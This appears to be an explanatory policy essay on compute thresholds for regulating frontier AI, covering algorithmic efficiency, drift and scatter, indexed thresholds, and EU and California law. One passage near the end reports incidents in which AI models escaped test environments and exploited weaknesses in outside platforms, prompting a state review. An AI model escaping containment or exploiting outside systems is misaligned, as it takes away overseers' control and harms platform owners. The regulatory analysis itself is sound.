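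The statement names no models and gives no totals, so it does not show how many exceed the European threshold of 10^25. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute for any larger model that a smaller Claude may have learned from.

"Most" also allows for exceptions, which could be the models of greatest concern. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks that the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, may have used more than 10^26. If so, a threshold at that level still catches the company's strongest models but misses the next strongest. The commenter had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for one series of Claude models and lowered the figure after the disclosure. Studies of algorithmic efficiency depend on outside estimates like this, and an error that large in the compute figures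 carries over into the estimate of e.

Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their figures. This matters for regulation because lowering a threshold works much better when all developers share the efficiency gains than when only one has them.

### Drift and scatter

Suppose four models, A to D, are trained with 3, 6, 12 and 40 × 10^25 operations, and that models become dangerous at the capability that once required 10^26 operations. That is an effective compute of 10 in the units of this table.

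| Model | Training compute (× 10^25) | Effective compute, old methods | Effective compute, all nine times more efficient | Effective compute, only A nine times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 54 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 108 | 12 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 360 | 40 |

With the old methods, a threshold of 10^26 separates the dangerous models, C and D, which exceed it, from the harmless ones, A and B, which don't. If all four developers become nine times more efficient, all four models are dangerous and the old threshold misses A and B. This is pure drift, and a regulator that knows e can correct for it, here by dividing the threshold by nine. The new threshold of 1.1 × 10^25 covers all four models and would still leave out a harmless one trained with 10^25.

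Now suppose that only A's developer finds the better method. A, C and D are dangerous and B is harmless, but B used twice as much compute as A. Because of this scatter, no threshold can catch A without also catching B.

The size of the problem depends on how much developers differ in efficiency. If the least efficient developer needs s times as much compute as the most efficient one, there is a range of training compute, with its top s times its bottom, in which a FLOP count cannot separate dangerous models from harmless ones. With the 41-fold difference that Mertens and colleagues found, a range ending at 10^26 operations would begin at about 2.4 × 10^24. Moving the threshold within that range trades missed models for false alarms without narrowing the range.

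Even models released in the same year can differ widely in how much compute they need to reach the same performance. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. The training cost about half a million dollars. On mathematical reasoning, the reduction in compute was 127-fold. These figures compare loss before post-training, so the gap between the finished products may be larger or smaller. But at the 50-fold reduction, a developer with Magic's method would need only 2 × 10^23 operations to match a base model that DeepSeek's method produces with 10^25.

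Scatter can be temporary, because a new method often begins with one developer and spreads to the others. DeepSeek, for example, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months. Once the developers of B, C and D have copied A's method and retrained their models, all four models are dangerous and the lower threshold sorts models correctly again. Until then, a regulator that wants to examine A must examine B as well, or find A by some means other than its compute.

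## Ways of moving the threshold, and what regulators have done

Better algorithms give a regulator one reason to lower a compute threshold and another to raise it, which Heim and Koessler describe as a regulatory dilemma. Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves keeps it tied to the same level of capability. But the same improvements let start-ups and universities afford that capability, so a lower threshold puts legal duties on developers with little money and gives the regulator more developers to supervise. A training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match that model two years later for about $8 million.

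If chip prices also halve in those two years, the cost falls to about $4 million. This second saving comes from better price-performance, which means that a given sum buys more compute. It brings in more developers without changing what a given amount of compute can produce. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator might raise the threshold to spare the newcomers, but point out that society then accepts more risk. Total risk may already be growing, because more developers are training models of the same capability.

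Regulators could also have reason to raise the threshold if tests showed that models just above it are harmless, or if defences improved, for example because software companies learned to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold should not have to fall faster than algorithmic efficiency rises, but this is true only if other conditions stay the same or improve. They also mention that malicious actors could become more numerous and more willing to use AI, and in that case the threshold might have to fall faster.

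Commentators on California's law already disagree about which way its threshold should move. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the annual review of definitions as a remedy for "scope creep" as more models cross 10^26. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that an unchanged threshold will miss equally powerful models trained with less compute. The obvious remedy for scope creep is to raise the threshold, while the obvious way to catch models trained with less compute is to lower it.

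### What should stay constant?

Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 operations. Each year efficiency triples, the largest training run grows fourfold, and a dollar buys 40% more compute. Heim and Koessler report the fourfold growth trend, and the other two rates are only for illustration. After two years, the right threshold depends on what the regulator wants to hold constant.

| Held constant | Threshold after two years | Compute that the old methods would have needed for a model at the threshold |
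|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| The number itself | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Cost of the training run | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Distance from the largest run | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

The gap between the highest and lowest thresholds grows by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12 each year, so after two years the highest is 144 times the lowest. Better estimates of efficiency would not close the gap, because catching a particular dangerous ability and watching the leading developers are different aims. Leaving the threshold unchanged is roughly a compromise between them, though nobody chose it for that reason.

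Regulators who index a threshold, so that it moves by a formula fixed in advance, have to choose what to hold constant. California nearly adopted an indexed threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It used the cost of training as well as compute. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, one of the bill's tests for fine-tuned models was whether the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices, and the state would have adjusted that sum for consumer inflation every year from 2026. This keeps the financial burden constant, but as chips get cheaper, the same money buys more operations. A threshold in dollars therefore rises when measured in FLOP, while a threshold meant to stay at the same capability would have to fall.

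### Revision by a regulator

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after the veto, suggests asking when a developer can find out that a rule covers it, and whether outsiders can check. It warns that companies left to decide for themselves whether a law applies may not comply, and cites earlier AI policy in New York. Another consideration is whether the threshold tracks a model's danger or only its rank among other models.

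A fixed number that a regulator revises from time to time does well on all of these. A developer can compare its planned compute with the number before training, provided that the regulator gives notice of changes and exempts runs already under way. Outsiders can check the compute used against cloud companies' records. The regulator can also take account of test results, accidents and improved defences, which no simple formula includes. Heim and Koessler want even an automatic threshold to leave room for such decisions.

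The weakness of revising a threshold by hand is that somebody has to keep doing it. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that a regulator should check at least every couple of months whether its threshold needed changing. Hooker objects that constant revision takes technical work and damages the threshold's credibility. A formula would avoid both problems, but it would need an agreed rate of efficiency improvement. At the Reason Foundation's rate, a doubling every 16 months, a formula would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^25 in two years, while a tenfold annual improvement would lower it to 10^24.

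### Following the largest run

A formula based on the largest training run needs no estimate of efficiency. Heim and Koessler mention setting the threshold at the compute of the largest run so far, or at a tenth of that.

The main attraction of a relative threshold is a steady workload for regulators. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26. They forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would instead cover 14 to 16 new models a year. A small government office could examine that many in some depth, but probably not a total that keeps growing.

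If the threshold depended on the largest training run so far, developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the rule covers them. They know their own compute but usually not their competitors', and a rival might complete a larger run while theirs is still going. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and announcing a threshold once a year, but it would depend on every leading developer to report honestly. One developer could also move the threshold for everyone. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which used 10^27 operations. If a company then used 10^28 on a wasteful run, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27 and exempt many models that were no safer than before.

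More importantly, the largest training run does not necessarily produce the most capable model. David Sacks estimated that the leading models of late 2026 used roughly 10^27 operations, which would put the threshold at 10^26. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule meant to follow the leading developers would have missed these models.

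### Ranking models on an index

Hooker would rank models by an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and direct audits to the top 5 to 10 percent released each year. She expects a predictable number of audits to help new government safety institutes build their skills. Her approach would also ensure that regulators examine models already in use and not only hypothetical future ones. Regulators could rank specialised models separately, so that a biological model is compared with other biological models and not with chatbots that use far more compute.

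She compares this with two existing policies. The US government exempts consumer loans from certain rules based on their size, and it adjusts the cutoff for inflation to keep its real value the same. For AI, this would mean keeping the threshold at the same capability. The EU, by contrast, uses a relative measure. It counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, so the poverty line rises when typical incomes rise, even if the poor are no worse off than before.

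Hooker's proposal is closer to the poverty line, but it is even more relative. Everyone could in principle earn more than 60% of the median, but some models will always be in the top 5%. If developers release 200 models in a year, the regulator examines 10 to 20 of them, whether two are dangerous or a hundred. The number also depends on what counts as a separate model. Adding 2,000 minor variants to the list would raise the number examined to between 110 and 220, though the danger might be the same.

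Ho and colleagues have already built a general index of this kind, which can score even models that never took the same tests. But the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so measurement error could determine which of two similar models falls above the cut-off. A general index may also miss the risks that matter most. Hooker recommends specialised tests for risks that worry governments, such as biological weapons, and would let the index change as their concerns change.

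A developer cannot know before training how its model will rank, because that depends on the model's test results and on every other model released that year. Using the previous year's cut-off would remove the uncertainty about other models, but the developer would still not know its own model's results. Like other capability tests, the index therefore suits duties that begin at release. Outsiders can repeat the tests if they have access to the model. Hooker says that dynamic compute thresholds will not solve every problem, so she wants to combine compute with other measures.

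### Effective compute and loss

Effective compute adjusts a model's training compute for the quality of the methods used to build it. If regulators could measure it for each model, a single threshold would deal with both drift and scatter. It would cover the efficient model A from the previous section's four hypothetical models, but not B.

Calculating effective compute, however, requires measuring the finished model's performance and working out how much compute an older method would have needed to match it. Heim and Koessler point out that the result is only as good a sign of risk as the chosen measure of performance. Benchmarks reflect a model's real abilities better than loss does, but loss is harder to manipulate.

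Before training a model, developers can only forecast its effective compute, and these forecasts are unreliable. Outsiders would need confidential information to check the figures, and publishing them could reveal a company's advances to competitors. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, though they consider it highly promising and imagine a mature version, based on a standard set of benchmarks, as a sort of GDP per capita for AI. For now, they think it suits companies, which have the necessary data and can use it to decide when a model needs new safety tests.

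A regulator could instead base the threshold on loss. This would account for better pre-training methods without converting them into compute. But pre-training loss doesn't capture what later reinforcement learning adds, as with OpenAI's o3. Developers would also have to measure loss on the same text for the figures to be comparable. As with effective compute, the final figure would come too late for duties that must begin before training.

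### What the EU and California have done

The EU and California both chose fixed numbers. The European threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, about two years after the AI Act came into force. Heim and Koessler think the Act requires the threshold to move, because the Act refers to the most advanced models without naming a date.

At the rates used in the table, a threshold that followed the largest run would have risen from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 in those two years, and one that tracked a fixed level of capability would have fallen to 1.1 × 10^24. The Commission has some support in the Act for either change, because the Act's standard rises with the most advanced models but the Act also lists better algorithms as a reason for amendment. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 avoids choosing between the two, but the number of models above it grows each year.

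In California, successive bills gave officials less and less power to change the threshold. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis. Under a later version, according to another California Assembly analysis, the Department of Technology could only offer guidance to the legislature. The final law kept that arrangement.

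This is a weak mechanism for a number that may need frequent changes. Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to keep the ability to change the metric as well as the value, because efficiency was improving fast and developers were shifting compute from training to inference. The department can at least recommend either change. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it accepted public comments until 1 June 2026 for a first report due by 1 January 2027.

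In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered a separate expert review of California's AI safety laws. The state published the results on 18 November, after dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review's broader proposals would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. They would also let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

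None of these headline proposals sets a new compute threshold, and some would make the threshold less important. A standard that applies to all AI companies doesn't need one. A limit on AI that designs its successors would depend on what a developer does with a model, so it could apply to small models as well as large ones. But independent testing is too expensive to carry out in depth on every model, so California would still need some way of choosing which models to test most thoroughly.

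The proposals are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The Department of Technology's recommendations are due around then, so legislators could consider the threshold and the new duties together.

### The dispute over 10^25

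Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers because capable models now need less compute. Sacks objects to that threshold mainly because of the cost to smaller companies.

Anthropic's proposal to cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 is not extreme if the aim is to hold capability constant. President Biden's order introduced the higher number in October 2023. If efficiency triples each year, three years of progress would justify a threshold of about 3.7 × 10^24, so the proposal would correct only part of the drift. Sacks is right that many more companies can afford to train at the lower number, since the main training run costs about $7 million at the 2024 prices.

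But Anthropic's proposal is limited to large developers, which answers much of his objection. If "large" meant more than $500 million in annual revenue, as it does in California, a start-up that could not afford to comply could still train a model above 10^25 without taking on the new duties. The limit also eases Heim and Koessler's dilemma, because a regulator could lower the compute threshold without extending the duties to every small developer that crosses it.

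The drawback is that a small company with an efficient and dangerous model would be exempt. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues caution against thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees. They give DeepSeek as an example of a small developer whose models can be influential and risky.
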